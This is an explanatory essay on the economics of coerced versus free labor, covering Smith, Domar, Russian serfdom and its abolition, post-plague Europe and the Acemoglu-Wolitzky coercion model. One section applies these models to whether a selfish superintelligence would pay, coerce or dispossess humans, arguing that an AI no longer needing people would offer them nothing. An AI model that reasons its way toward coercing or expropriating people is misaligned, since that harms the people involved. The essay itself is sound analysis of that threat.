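# The economics of coerced and free labor, and what it implies about whether a powerful AI would pay people, coerce them or take what they own

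## The question and the economic ideas behind it

The economics of coerced and free labor is about whether powerful people pay others to work or force them to, a choice they have faced in most societies. Coerced labor is work that someone obtains by force or by threatening to make the worker worse off for refusing. It includes slavery, serfdom and camp labor. Free labor is work that a person may refuse or leave, so the employer must offer terms the person accepts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) write in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that most labor transactions in the past were coercive, as are a significant share of those in many developing countries today. A powerful party can also do without the workers and take what they own. Economists and historians have long tried to work out when each of these options benefits the stronger party, and some writers on artificial intelligence now draw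 on their answers.

### Adam Smith's two claims

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the work of free people "comes cheaper in the end" than the work of slaves. In Book III he went further and called slaves' work "the dearest of any", although it appears to cost the master only their keep.

Smith's main reason was that someone who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible, so the master can get anything beyond the cost of that person's keep only by violence. Smith also thought the keep itself was wasteful, because a "negligent master or careless overseer" manages the money that maintains a slave, whereas a free laborer manages his own and is frugal with it. He argued that even a partial stake changes conduct. The French sharecropper kept half the harvest, so he wanted it to be large, but he would not put his own savings into the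 land because the landlord would take half of whatever they yielded.

David Hume had already made a shorter version of this argument, which Garrett (2025) discusses alongside Smith's in *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets*. Hume reasoned that a master feeds and clothes a slave as he would a servant, loses the purchase price as well, and gets less work, because the fear of a whipping drives people less than the fear of dismissal. He limited the claim to "wherever hired servants can be procured" and appealed to the experience of planters. Garrett points out that planters had a motive to say this, because defenders of slavery liked to present it as an unprofitable service to the enslaved. Smith's own evidence was thin. He cited Roman writers on the decay of corn farming under slaves and remarked that free labor proved cheaper even in Boston, New York and Philadelphia, where wages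 were very high, but he gave no plantation's accounts in either passage.

Smith thought forced work cost more than free work, and that many masters insisted on it out of pride. He wrote that pride makes man "love to domineer" and hate having to persuade his inferiors, so he will generally prefer slaves wherever the law allows it and the crop is profitable enough to cover the expense. Sugar covered it most easily, followed by tobacco. Corn could not, which was why free workers did most of the work in the corn-growing English colonies.

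Yet Smith himself reported that West Indian sugar plantations, worked entirely by slaves, generally made much higher profits than any other cultivation known in Europe or America. Garrett reconciles this with Smith's rule by pointing to the unusual conditions of sugar planting. Planters enjoyed an effective monopoly, few free laborers would volunteer for places where field workers died in under ten years, and much of a planter's wealth consisted of the slaves themselves. On this reading, Smith meant his rule for legislators thinking about a nation's long-run wealth, and a planter looking at this year's profits could sensibly ignore it. *Adam Smith on Colonial Slavery* (Silva 2022) also stresses the colonial powers' trade policies, which Smith thought created the profits that made mass slavery affordable.

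To find out whether slave labor cost more than hired labor, one would have to compare a sugar estate worked by slaves with the same estate worked by hired hands, rather than compare sugar with corn. If the slave estate earned more, greed is enough to explain why the planter used slaves, without appealing to pride.

### The argument about AI

In debates about AI, Smith's reasoning supports an argument with these steps:

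1. Willing workers produce more than forced ones.
2. A powerful party that cares only for its own gain therefore prefers to pay its workers.
3. So a powerful AI, even a selfish one, would prefer to pay people.

The AI in question is usually an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at almost every task. The argument requires that the ASI choose whichever way of getting what it wants uses the fewest resources. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, explicitly assumes that an ASI will economize in pursuing its final goal, whatever that goal is. The argument doesn't require the ASI to be kind. Smith's remarks on pride even help the argument, because a machine that didn't enjoy commanding people would have one less reason to use force.

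But the cheapest way to get work done isn't necessarily the most productive. Willing workers produce more but also cost more, and a selfish employer cares about the difference between the value of what workers produce and what they cost.

### A farm with three workers

Suppose a landowner grows grain. One worker brings in 30 bushels a year, two bring in 54, three 72 and four 84. Marginal product is the extra output from one more worker, so it is 30 bushels for the first worker, then 24, 18 and 12. Subsistence, the consumption a worker needs to stay alive and able to work, is 10 bushels. Each worker also has an outside option, the best he or she can get by refusing or leaving, which here is a plot of free land that would yield 16 bushels for the same work.

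If the workers can leave, the landowner has to offer each of them 16 bushels. The landowner hires three workers, because the third adds 18 bushels and a fourth would add only 12. The three produce 72 bushels and receive 48 in wages, which leaves the landowner 24.

Now let the landowner hold the same three people by force. They receive bare subsistence, 30 bushels between them. They also work less hard, as Smith would expect, and the harvest drops by a sixth, to 60. From the remaining 30 bushels the landowner must meet the enforcement cost, which is the spending on guards, pursuit, supervision and law that keeps people working. If this comes to 4 bushels, the landowner clears 26 and force beats wages. If it comes to 8, the landowner clears 22 and wages win. Force pays whenever the saving on pay exceeds the lost output plus the enforcement cost:

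3 × (16 − 10) > (72 − 60) + enforcement cost

The break-even enforcement cost is therefore 6 bushels. Willing workers produced more throughout, but the landowner's choice also depended on how good the workers' alternatives were and how much it cost to hold them.

These quantities are less fixed in practice than in the farm example. Subsistence, for instance, may or may not include the cost of raising children. Smith observed that wages must usually be somewhat above what keeps the worker alive, or workers could not raise children and would die out in a generation. He cited an estimate by the economist Richard Cantillon that the poorest laborer had to earn at least double his own keep. A master who can buy replacement workers may leave out the cost of raising children.

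Workers' outside options depend on whether employers bid against one another. Smith thought employers everywhere tacitly agreed not to raise wages and broke the agreement only when workers were scarce. In New York, which was growing, a common laborer earned the equivalent of 24 pence sterling a day, compared with 18 pence in London. But scarcity also makes it more valuable to hold a worker captive. In the 2009 working-paper version of their article, Acemoglu and Wolitzky contrast the economist Evsey Domar's hypothesis, which links scarce labor to coercion, with accounts of feudalism's decline that link scarce labor to freedom.

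Even the premise that force lowers effort is open to dispute, because coercion raises effort in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The slides for Acemoglu (2020), *Political Economy Lecture 3*, give the mechanism. The employer spends money on "guns", and a worker who turns down the job gets the outside option minus the harm those guns do. Workers therefore accept contracts with lower pay or harsher punishment that they would otherwise refuse, and the employer can extract hard work more cheaply. This conflicts with Smith partly because his slave gets only his keep, however well he works, while the coerced worker in the model can still earn a wage that depends on results.

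### Private profit and aggregate surplus

Private profit is what the owner or employer gains, excluding costs to the workers. Aggregate surplus is the value of output minus all the costs of producing it, including the workers' own. On the farm, each worker gives up 16 bushels by not working the free plot, which is a cost in aggregate surplus whether or not the landowner pays it. With enforcement at 4 bushels, the two arrangements compare as follows.

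| Arrangement | Landowner's private profit | Workers' gain or loss compared with leaving | Aggregate surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 72 − 48 = 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Force | 60 − 30 − 4 = 26 | −18 | 8 |

The landowner gains 2 bushels by switching to force and the workers lose 18, so the surplus falls by 16, even without counting beatings or broken families. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, define aggregate surplus this way for American slavery, and they concede that the harms enslaved people suffered are inherently hard to quantify. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains their approach by separating the "business of slavery" from the "economics of slavery", and compares the planter to a company that pollutes without having to consider the full harm to society.

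So slavery could be both inefficient and profitable, and a selfish master acts on the profit. Likewise, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion always reduces total welfare, but employers still choose it when it increases their profits.

The workers would gain 18 bushels a year from freedom and the landowner would lose 2, so force destroys 16 bushels of surplus. In principle the workers could buy their freedom, since any yearly payment between 2 and 18 bushels would leave both sides better off, but the deal is hard to make. Workers who can legally own nothing have nothing to pay with. A promise to pay later is worth little to a landowner who cannot enforce it once they have left. The workers also need some assurance that the landowner will not take the payment and keep them anyway.

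### Taking work and taking land

Expropriation means taking people's property, land or output without their consent and without paying what it is worth. It differs from coercing labor because the stronger party wants what people have rather than their continued work. A landowner who wants workers has a reason to keep them alive and fit as long as each adds more than he or she costs, but this gives the landowner no reason to leave them their plots or savings. If the landowner wants a plot for pasture, he has no use for the family living there and a reason to remove them.

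The two can also go together. Suppose the landowner seizes the free land, and the workers' best alternative falls from 16 bushels to 10. They must now accept a wage of 10 bushels. If they still work as hired hands do, the harvest stays at 72 and the landowner's profit rises to 42, minus what the landowner spends to keep people off the seized land. That is far more than either wages or force brought in before, and every worker remains legally free to refuse the job. Dippel, Greif and Trefler's *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* models this idea. In the model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail smallholders who squat on land, so that working outside the plantations is worth less. Such an eviction is expropriation, and it is also labor coercion in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense because it works by making refusal worse. The fact that a strong party paid its workers is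 therefore weak evidence that it left their property alone.

Ottobah Cugoano, whom planters enslaved, would have objected to drawing the line here at all. Slavers took him from the Gold Coast when he was ten and shipped him to Grenada. He later became free in London and wrote against the slave trade. Garrett explains that Cugoano saw slavery as theft of persons and of all their property and children, not as a kind of labor comparable to employment. This seems right as a description of the wrong, and Garrett finds it missing from Smith. The economic distinction has the narrower purpose of separating cases where the stronger party loses something if the weaker one dies or leaves from cases where it does not.

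### From past masters to an AI

Nobody has observed a superintelligence deciding how to treat people, so the evidence has to come from other unequal relationships. The farm calculation gives some reason to think that human history is relevant, because it depends on output, upkeep, alternatives and the cost of force, not on the master being human. Past masters faced very different values of these four factors. The workers would be human in both cases, so what is known about how people respond to pay and threats should carry over. Explanations based on the masters' psychology carry over less well. These include the love of domination in Smith's account and the lack of sympathy across ranks that Garrett also finds there.

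The main difference between past masters and a powerful AI is that the masters all needed people's work, while an AI that could run machines to do everything people do would not. A planter could replace one worker with another but could not do without workers. Smith assumed this dependence when he wrote that a master can hold out longer than his workers in a wage dispute, but over time may need them as much as they need him. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a partial loss of this dependence, in which workers and unions lose leverage because employers can use AI instead.

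In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) measures an AI's need for people by θ, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human support. An AI that cares nothing for people and has nothing to fear from them would give up at most a share 1 − θ of all resources to secure their cooperation. As θ approaches 1 and the AI stops needing people, that share falls to zero.

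The farm example gives the same result. Suppose the landowner acquires a machine that does a worker's job equally well and costs 9 bushels a year to run. A worker needs 10 bushels a year to live, so the landowner would no longer hire anyone who had to live on the wage, and would have no use for a captive either. The plot of land that gave the worker 16 bushels would be as productive as before.

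## Russia, where scarce peasants were bound to the land and later freed

Landlords in sixteenth-century Russia had plenty of land but too few people to work it. An estate without peasants earned nothing, and peasants were free to leave. The government took that freedom away over about a hundred years, and a later government restored it in 1861. Economists treat the loss of that freedom as the standard case of scarce labor leading to coercion. Its restoration lets them measure unusually well how much coercion had reduced output.

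### How peasants lost the right to leave

Economists take their account from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky, whose history of Russia appeared in 1906. Domar (1969) retold it in *The Causes of Slavery* and built a theory on it. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden to the west and the Crimean Tatars to the south. It spent 50 of the 103 years after 1492 at war with its western enemies alone, and Ivan the Terrible reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms in one of these wars.

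Taxes could not pay for forces of that size, so the state paid in land. A servitor, a man who owed the tsar military service, received an estate and had to support and arm himself from its peasants' payments and labor. The peasants were still free. The servitor usually gave them a loan and let them farm all or part of his land on their own account.

This worked badly because other landlords wanted the same peasants. The great nobles and the Church could offer better terms and more protection than an ordinary servitor. From 1552, Russia conquered the Volga basin and opened up large areas of better soil. Peasants left the center of the country in great numbers, partly for the land and partly to escape high taxes, Ivan's terror and Tatar raids. The civil and foreign wars of 1598 to 1613 devastated what remained of the center.

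The great nobles usually won the bidding for peasants, so they favored free movement, while the servitors wanted to stop it. Ivan broke much of the nobles' power and the civil wars weakened them further, which left the peasants without their most useful allies. In 1610 and 1611, gentry leaders negotiating to put a Polish prince on the throne asked for a clause forbidding peasants to move. The treasury also opposed migration because it upset tax collection. Even peasant communities objected, since until the next census those who stayed had to pay the taxes of those who had left.

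Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, date the first legal limits on movement to the late fifteenth century. For a time peasants could still change landlords on permitted days of the year, but the law code of 1649 declared them the property of their estates and made migration a crime. Landlords gained the right to sell, buy and lease their serfs and had almost full discretion over how much labor or payment to demand.

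Kliuchevsky thought that debt, more than law, had kept peasants from leaving. *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (Conning and Kevane, 2005) describes how this could happen. A peasant took a loan and pledged his own service for it, often working only to cover the interest, so the debt never shrank. If he broke off his service or could not pay, a court could make him a permanent bondsman, and his children inherited that status. Other historians, including Boris Grekov and Jerome Blum, put more weight on legislation, such as the "Forbidden Years" in which the government suspended the right to leave. Domar pointed out that if debt held peasants as firmly as Kliuchevsky believed, the government had no need to forbid them to go.

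A landlord acting alone could do little about labor scarcity, because any neighbor who took in his runaways gained a worker. Only a law that bound all the landlords could stop them from bidding against each other for peasants.

### Why abundant land made force attractive

Domar's theory starts from a country with unlimited good land that anyone can farm. Each additional worker produces as much as the last, because he can farm fresh land. An employer must pay him at least what he could make on his own farm, which is everything he produces, so nobody can live on rent.

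Suppose the government now gives a small class the sole right to own land. Peasants have to work for a landlord, but they can choose which one, so competition among landlords keeps peasants' pay close to their full output. The landlords get a substantial income only when the government also abolishes the peasants' right to move. Landlords then no longer have to compete for workers, and each can take whatever his peasants produce above subsistence.

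Domar concluded that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously". The American North had free land and free farmers in the colonial period and the nineteenth century, so it had mostly family farms and no large class living on rents. Russia after 1649 had abundant land and a landowning class, but its peasants were not free. A crowded country can have both free peasants and landowners who do not work, because land there is scarce enough to earn a rent.

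In a hypothetical example, a peasant on abundant land produces 100 units a year and needs 40 to subsist. An extra peasant adds almost as much as the average, so a free peasant earns about 95. A lord who hires a peasant keeps about 5, while a lord who owns a serf keeps up to 60 before enforcement costs. A servitor who needs 300 units a year for his household, horse and weapons would therefore need about 60 hired peasants, or as few as 5 serfs.

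If the population then grows until the land is crowded, average output falls to 60 and an extra peasant adds only 42, so the wage also falls to 42. Subsistence stays at 40.

| | Abundant land | Crowded land |
|---|---|---|
| Average output per peasant | 100 | 60 |
| Free wage | 95 | 42 |
| Subsistence | 40 | 40 |
| Lord keeps from a hired peasant | 5 | 18 |
| Lord keeps from a serf, before enforcement cost | 60 | 20 |
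| Advantage of serfdom, before enforcement cost and poorer work | 55 | 2 |

On crowded land the lord does well with or without serfdom, because land is scarce and he collects rent on it. Serfdom adds only 2 units to his income, and hiring a single guard or getting slightly worse work from unwilling serfs would cancel that gain. On abundant land serfdom adds 55 units, so a lord would still prefer serfs even if they produced half as much as free workers.

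Domar's general condition is the comparison from the grain farm with its terms rearranged. Let P stand for output per worker and W for what the worker costs, with f for free and s for slave, and count supervision and similar expenses in W<sub>s</sub>. An owner who thinks only of his own profit will refuse to free his slaves unless

P<sub>f</sub> − P<sub>s</sub> > W<sub>f</sub> − W<sub>s</sub>

Better tools and more capital may widen the gap in output between free and coerced workers, but they also tend to raise wages, so Domar saw no reason to assume that progress by itself makes coerced labor unprofitable. He thought population growth was more likely to end it, because owning people brings no gain once wages have fallen to subsistence. Workers then "become free provided they stay poor", as he put it.

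Some features of Russian life fit the theory well. Serfs survived and multiplied although many spent half their time or more working for the lord, so their labor must have yielded far more than they needed to live. Russians also measured a landowner by how many peasants he owned. In Pushkin's story *Dubrovsky*, the old squire owns seventy "souls", meaning registered male peasants, and a prince owns three thousand. Novelists of the period seldom mention how much land a landowner had.

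### What scarcity leaves unexplained

Domar thought scarce labor was neither enough to produce serfdom nor necessary for it. Without help from a government, free land produces free farmers, as it did in the American North. And a government could keep serfdom going after the free land had run out, or impose it then, as the authorities did in the Russian Ukraine in the eighteenth century. He used "government" broadly, to mean anyone able to keep order and use force, whether a king, an assembly of landowners or a single magnate.

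A fall in population therefore makes each peasant more valuable to employers and able to demand more, but it also gives landlords more to gain by taking away the peasants' right to demand anything. The theory does not predict which side will win. In western Europe after the Black Death, the peasants mostly won, and Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little use there. He treated politics as determined outside the model and said that this seriously weakened it.

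The order of events is also a problem. In Poland-Lithuania, peasants moved to the open lands of Ukraine and lost their freedom, but Domar could not establish which came first. Kliuchevsky believed that harsher serfdom had driven the peasants out. In Russia, the earliest limits on peasants' movement came half a century before the conquest of the Volga, so the great migration cannot have started the process of binding them to the land, though it could still explain why the servitors pressed so hard to finish it.

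Labor scarcity still determines how much landlords stand to gain from coercion, but whether they can use it depends on politics. *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie's study of serfdom in Bohemia, similarly found that economic fundamentals helped to shape the institution, though politics and other factors could matter too.

Domar presented his idea as a revival of one that the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had argued in *Slavery as an Industrial System* (1900), using anthropological and historical evidence from many societies. Nieboer held that slavery and serfdom occur only among peoples with "open resources", such as land free for the taking, and that people depend on wages only where resources are closed. He credited earlier writers, including Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who wrote on colonization in the 1830s. Domar thought Nieboer had overstated the case by ignoring governments and overlooking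 that serfdom can outlive the labor scarcity that caused it.

### Who owned the land

Domar said little about how the distribution of land affects a landlord's choice. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* (2004) puts Domar's hypothesis into a formal model in which labor scarcity, farming methods and land ownership all affect that choice. Conning and Michael Kevane then worked through a numerical version.

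Their imaginary economy has 100 units of land and 100 units of labor. Two landlords own 80 percent of the land, and 80 peasant households share the rest. Output on a farm depends on land (T), labor (L) and the farmer's skill (S):

q = T<sup>0.45</sup> L<sup>0.45</sup> S<sup>0.1</sup>

Conning and Kevane assume that nobody can buy or hire skill, or extract it by force. A landlord can make a captive dig but cannot make him manage a farm well. This gives slavery a cost that Domar left out. If landlords enslave half the peasants, they get labor for bare subsistence, but the captives' skill is wasted and the land earns less rent. With these numbers, landlords do better with free tenants below about 1.25 units of land per unit of labor, and with slaves above that. The calculation ignores enforcement costs, which would raise the threshold.

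So Domar's prediction holds in the model, with a qualification in favor of freedom. The qualification would be small if the landlord wanted digging and large if the landlord wanted work that needs judgment.

Landownership can lower peasants' incomes even when nobody is a slave. If the two landlords compete, the peasants together receive 62 of the economy's 100 units of output. Suppose instead that the landlords agree not to deal with each other's peasants. Each offers his own peasants a plot to rent, on condition that they also work on his farm. A household that refuses has only its own small holding, and all 80 holdings together yield 47.4 units. The landlords can therefore push the peasants' total down to just above 47.4. Output is still 100 and every contract is voluntary, but the landlords have taken almost 15 units from the peasants by removing their other offers. The more land the landlords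 own at the start, the less a peasant can produce alone and the worse the terms he will accept.

Such an agreement is fragile, because each landlord could profit by luring away the other's tenants with slightly better terms. Conning and Kevane see serfdom as a solution, since banning tenants from leaving stops the poaching. That fits the Russian record. Two landlords might keep a private bargain, but thousands of servitors competing with great nobles and monasteries could not, so they turned to the tsar for a ban.

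### What emancipation did to output

By 1858 privately owned serfs made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia. Most of the others were state peasants, who were formally free and paid fixed taxes and rents. In February 1861 Tsar Alexander II's government freed the serfs.

Emancipation came in two stages. First, serfs received their personal freedom immediately and without charge. Landlords could no longer sell them, punish them or raise their dues, which became a fixed rent for the land the peasants used. Then, over about twenty years, peasant communes bought the land from the landlords.

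Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) measured the consequences in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*. Their data, described in their 2017 draft, cover 46 provinces from the end of the eighteenth century through the nineteenth. They measured farm productivity by the ratio of grain harvested to grain sown, because nobody had recorded labor and other inputs consistently before and after 1861. They measured nutrition by the height of army recruits by year of birth.

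The share of serfs ranged from 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk province to 83 percent in Mogilev. If serfdom held output back, provinces with many serfs should have improved more after 1861 than provinces with few. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole empire equally, such as good weather, and the researchers also allowed for a separate long-run trend in each province. They found no sign that provinces with many serfs were already improving faster before the reform.

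Some other cause might still have favored those provinces after 1861, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya used differences in serfdom that resulted from Catherine the Great's confiscation of Orthodox Church lands in 1764. Most peasants on those lands became state peasants rather than private serfs. Provinces where monasteries had owned many people therefore had fewer serfs in 1858, for a reason that had little to do with their prospects in 1861. The estimates based on these differences were in the same direction and somewhat larger.

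The published results are large. *This land is my land* (2018), a summary by the American Economic Association (AEA), gives these figures:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of abolition |
|---|---|
| Agricultural output | +16% |
| Industrial output | +37% |
| Russia's GDP | +17.7% |
| Height of people born into former serf families after emancipation | +0.78 cm |

The percentages compare Russia's output in the second half of the century with what it would have produced had serfdom continued. Despite the gain, the provinces with many serfs only partly caught up with the others. After American emancipation, by contrast, output per person in the South fell.

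According to the AEA, three-quarters of the effect of emancipation appeared within ten years, which is too soon for schooling or heavy investment to explain it. Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the main cause was the end of what economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a serf household works harder one year and harvests 15 units more than usual, and the landlord raises its dues by 15 units from the next year on. The household benefits from the extra work for only one year, so it does better to hold back and look poor. Once the law had fixed the dues, the household could keep whatever extra it grew.

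Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested this explanation by looking for landlords who had kept dues steady before 1861. These landlords should have found it easier to agree with their peasants on the fixed rent, since the agreement only put existing practice in writing. The study therefore used the share of serfs who agreed to sign as a proxy for steady dues. Emancipation raised grain yields only where landlords had been unable to commit to steady dues, which was the case in most provinces. The evidence is indirect, but it suggests that much of serfdom's inefficiency came from the landlord's freedom to change the terms. Serfs who could rely on fixed dues seem to have farmed about as well as they did after emancipation.

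### Why the land reform worked against it

The second stage of the reform, in which communes bought their land, reduced the gains from emancipation. Emancipation happened everywhere in the sample in 1861, but communes bought their land at different times, so Markevich and Zhuravskaya could estimate the two effects separately. They tracked the share of peasants in each province who had signed a purchase contract by each year.

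Landlords had a say in the timing, so it was not random. Those who had mortgaged their estates to state banks tended to delay, because their rents exceeded the interest on their loans. The researchers used these old debts to predict how quickly each province would complete the reform. This method is valid only if indebtedness was unrelated to how farming would develop after 1861. They argue that the gentry had borrowed mainly to keep up appearances, and they found no link between a province's debts and its yields in 1858.

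In the 2017 draft, emancipation on its own raised grain yields in an average province by about 35 percent, and the land reform lowered them by about 15 percent. The loss came from "repartition" communes, which could periodically redistribute plots among households, so a family had little reason to improve a field it might lose. The researchers found no such loss in communes where families kept the same plots permanently.

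Emancipation also gave peasants only limited freedom. They had to keep paying for their land, and the commune controlled the passports they needed to leave and held its members jointly responsible for taxes. The figures for 1861 therefore show what happened when peasants gained secure terms, and are weaker evidence of what full freedom of movement would have done.

### Whether the landlords gained, and why they waited

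Output rose, but whether landlords received any of the increase depended on the terms of the reform. In the earlier example of abundant land, the peasant might hold back as a serf and bring in 75 units instead of 100, of which his lord takes 35 and leaves him 40. If the reform then fixes his payment at 35, he starts bringing in 100 and keeps 65. The peasant gets the whole increase of 25, and the lord's income stays the same. The lord saves on supervision but loses the power to demand more later. If the peasant could have left for open land without owing any payments, the lord would have been left with 5.

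When Russia freed its serfs, landlords received nothing for the loss of the serfs themselves, but they kept a fixed rent and then received a price for the land. Landlords without debts got the full price when they signed the contract. For those who had mortgaged their land, the state cancelled the debt instead. That left them with neither rent nor cash, so they put off signing. For 15 percent of former serfs, negotiations dragged on until 1881, when a new law forced the purchases to begin.

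These estimates don't measure landlords' incomes directly, but those incomes probably fell. Russian GDP per person hardly grew in the three decades after 1861, while recruits from former serf families became taller. If peasants were eating better while average income stayed flat, some of what they ate would probably have gone to landlords before emancipation.

A landlord could have captured part of the gain without any reform. In the example, he could promise to take 45 units every year and no more. The peasant would bring in 100 and keep 55, and both would be better off than before. Some landlords did keep dues fixed. But most had trouble making such a promise believable, because they had the power to take the harvest and a serf could not hold them to it. They lost output as a result. This complicates the argument that a selfish master should prefer willing workers. Workers would put in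 the extra effort only for masters they had reason to trust, and a master who earned that trust could benefit from the effort while still owning them.

Domar's condition explains why few owners would free their serfs for profit, even where abolition served the national interest. Many owners had also pledged their serfs as security for loans. Serfs who wanted to buy their freedom faced the same obstacles as the captive workers on the grain farm.

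The state could overcome those obstacles. It lent the peasants 80 percent of the land's price and collected repayment over 49 years. Formally the peasants were paying for land, not freedom, but the state provided the credit and enforcement that a private bargain would have lacked.

The state also had its own reasons to free the serfs. Tsars had helped create serfdom to support an army. Officials had discussed emancipation since the late eighteenth century, but they acted only after Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, which convinced the government that the country had fallen behind. Alexander I had considered freeing the serfs in 1820. Markevich and Zhuravskaya calculate in their draft that if he had done so, Russia would have been about 50 percent richer by 1913. That figure rests on strong assumptions, but even if the true loss was much smaller,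 most of it fell on people other than the landlords.

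## Europe after the Black Death, where the same shortage had opposite results

The Black Death spread across Europe in the late 1340s and killed a large part of the population. The survivors had much more land per person, and landlords everywhere were short of workers. By 1500, serfdom had declined in most of western Europe, while landlords in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, and in most of eastern-central Europe were demanding more forced work than before. Historians call the change in the east the "second serfdom". A simple reading of Domar's hypothesis, in which scarcity alone leads landlords to use force, predicts harsher serfdom across the continent, so it does not explain the decline in the west.

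### Rival explanations

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, trace the debate to the economic historian Michael Postan, who argued from 1937 onward that a shortage of labor had freed England's peasants. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries the population grew and land ran short, so serfs had nowhere better to go and lords could demand more labor from them. After the plague, farms stood vacant and town workshops needed workers, so serfs had alternatives and lords had to ease their demands. In the early 1970s Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas applied the same reasoning to western Europe as a whole.

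According to Marian Małowist, eastern Europe was thinly populated in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and lords there also made concessions to peasants and relaxed labor coercion. Lords in the same region later responded to scarcity with force instead.

Robert Brenner rejected this line of explanation in 1976. He argued that land per worker rose across the continent after the plague, so this could not explain why serfdom declined in some societies and intensified in others. He thought the struggle between lords and peasants decided the outcome, and that the balance of power between them differed from place to place.

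Most later historians agreed that the outcome depended on conditions particular to each country, but disagreed about which ones. Some emphasized towns, where a runaway serf might find work, and others emphasized the state. In a revised version of *Was Domar Right?*, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) describe a Bohemian crown with mixed motives. Serfs paid most of its taxes and filled its army, so it had a reason to limit what landlords took from them. But it relied on the landlords to collect the taxes and pick the recruits. When serfs revolted, as they did repeatedly between 1680 and 1775, the crown sent troops to help the landlords and offered the serfs relief that had little effect. Like the tsars in Russia, it also stopped landlords from competing for each other's serfs.

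The order of events in Bohemia partly supports Brenner. Landlords increased forced labor in the half-century after 1350 and again after the nobility won the Hussite Wars in 1435. Between 1450 and 1500 the crown and parliament passed laws that entitled landlords to still more. But landlords also had a growing commercial motive. After 1550 many expanded their own farms and set up breweries, glassworks and ironworks, and they needed labor to produce goods for sale.

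### A model of guns, pay and punishment

Postan's argument fits the west and Domar's fits the east, but neither predicts which way a region will go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of coercion contains both arguments and gives a condition for each to prevail. It starts with one employer and one worker who has no savings, and it proceeds in four steps:

1. The employer buys a quantity of guns, *g*. Guns here mean anything that makes refusal costly, including guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of identity papers.
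2. The employer offers a contract with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
3. The worker accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she suffers harm worth *g* and then gets her outside option, *ū*, so refusing is worth *ū* − *g* to her.
4. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort, *a*, is the probability of success. The employer sees the result but not the effort.

The contract must therefore be worth at least *ū* − *g* to the worker, or she will refuse it. It must also leave her better off after success than after failure, by enough to make the effort worthwhile.

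Suppose a good harvest sells for 100 and a bad one for nothing, and the employer wants the worker to put in enough effort to produce a good harvest three years in four. For her, that effort is as bad as losing 10 a year. She will work that hard only if a good harvest leaves her 40 better off than a bad one. Her best alternative to the job is worth 20 to her. The employer can hire her without guns, or he can spend 2 on guns that would do her 8 worth of harm if she refused the job.

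| | Without guns | With guns |
|---|---|---|
| Wage after a good harvest | 40 | 32 |
| Punishment after a bad harvest | 0 | 8 |
| Worker's average gain, after the cost of effort | 20 | 12 |
| Employer's average profit, after the cost of guns | 45 | 49 |
| Total | 65 | 61 |

When the employer has guns, the worker accepts a contract worth 12, because refusing is now worth only 12 to her. She is still 40 better off after a good harvest than after a bad one, so she works as hard as before. Wages provide part of that incentive, and the threat of punishment provides the rest. The employer never uses the guns on her because she accepts the contract, but he does punish her after bad harvests.

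The general formula for the wage after success is

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*

Here *c*(*a*) is what the effort costs the worker and *c*′(*a*) is the rate at which that cost rises as she works harder. Each additional unit of guns lowers the wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, so on average an additional unit of guns saves him *a*. He keeps buying until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

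*ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*

The total cost of guns is *ηχ*(*g*), and each additional unit costs more than the one before. The number *η* is low where the law allows coercion and high where it forbids it.

This condition explains why effort and coercion are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. A unit of guns saves the employer 0.5 if the worker succeeds half the time and 0.9 if she succeeds nine times in ten, so an employer who wants hard work buys more guns. Guns also give him a reason to demand more effort, because they reduce the wages he pays for each additional good harvest in the example from 40 to 32.

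More productive employers also coerce more, because they gain more from each success. A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive employer. In many models of free labor markets, by contrast, workers are better off with a more productive employer because they share in its gains.

### How a better alternative protects a worker

In the model, an employer buys fewer guns when a worker's outside option improves. The better option forces him to pay her more after each success, so success is worth less to him and he asks for less effort. She then succeeds less often, and he pays the wage less often. Guns save him money by lowering that wage, so he now has less reason to buy them. The worker gains from both the better alternative and the reduced force, so an outside option that is worth one unit more raises her welfare by more than one unit.

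This result assumes that the employer can't dictate how hard the worker works and that she has no money to pay fines. If he could dictate her effort, or fine her heavily enough when she failed, each unit of guns would save him a full unit however often she succeeded. He would buy more guns at a given price, but the amount would no longer depend on her alternatives or on the price of the harvest. Better alternatives would still raise what he had to offer her, but would not reduce the force he used.

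### Why coercion lowers total welfare

In the example, the worker loses 8 and the employer gains 4. The employer spends 2 of the missing 4 units on guns. The other 2 are the average yearly harm from punishment, which hurts the worker by 8 one year in four and benefits nobody.

The same is true in general, because each unit of guns lowers the worker's welfare by one unit but saves the employer only *a*, which is always less than one, and he must also pay for the guns. The example holds effort fixed, but letting it change does not reverse the result. An employer with guns demands more work than one without, and if guns are cheap enough, he pushes effort past the point where the extra output is worth the strain. Output can then be very high while total welfare is low.

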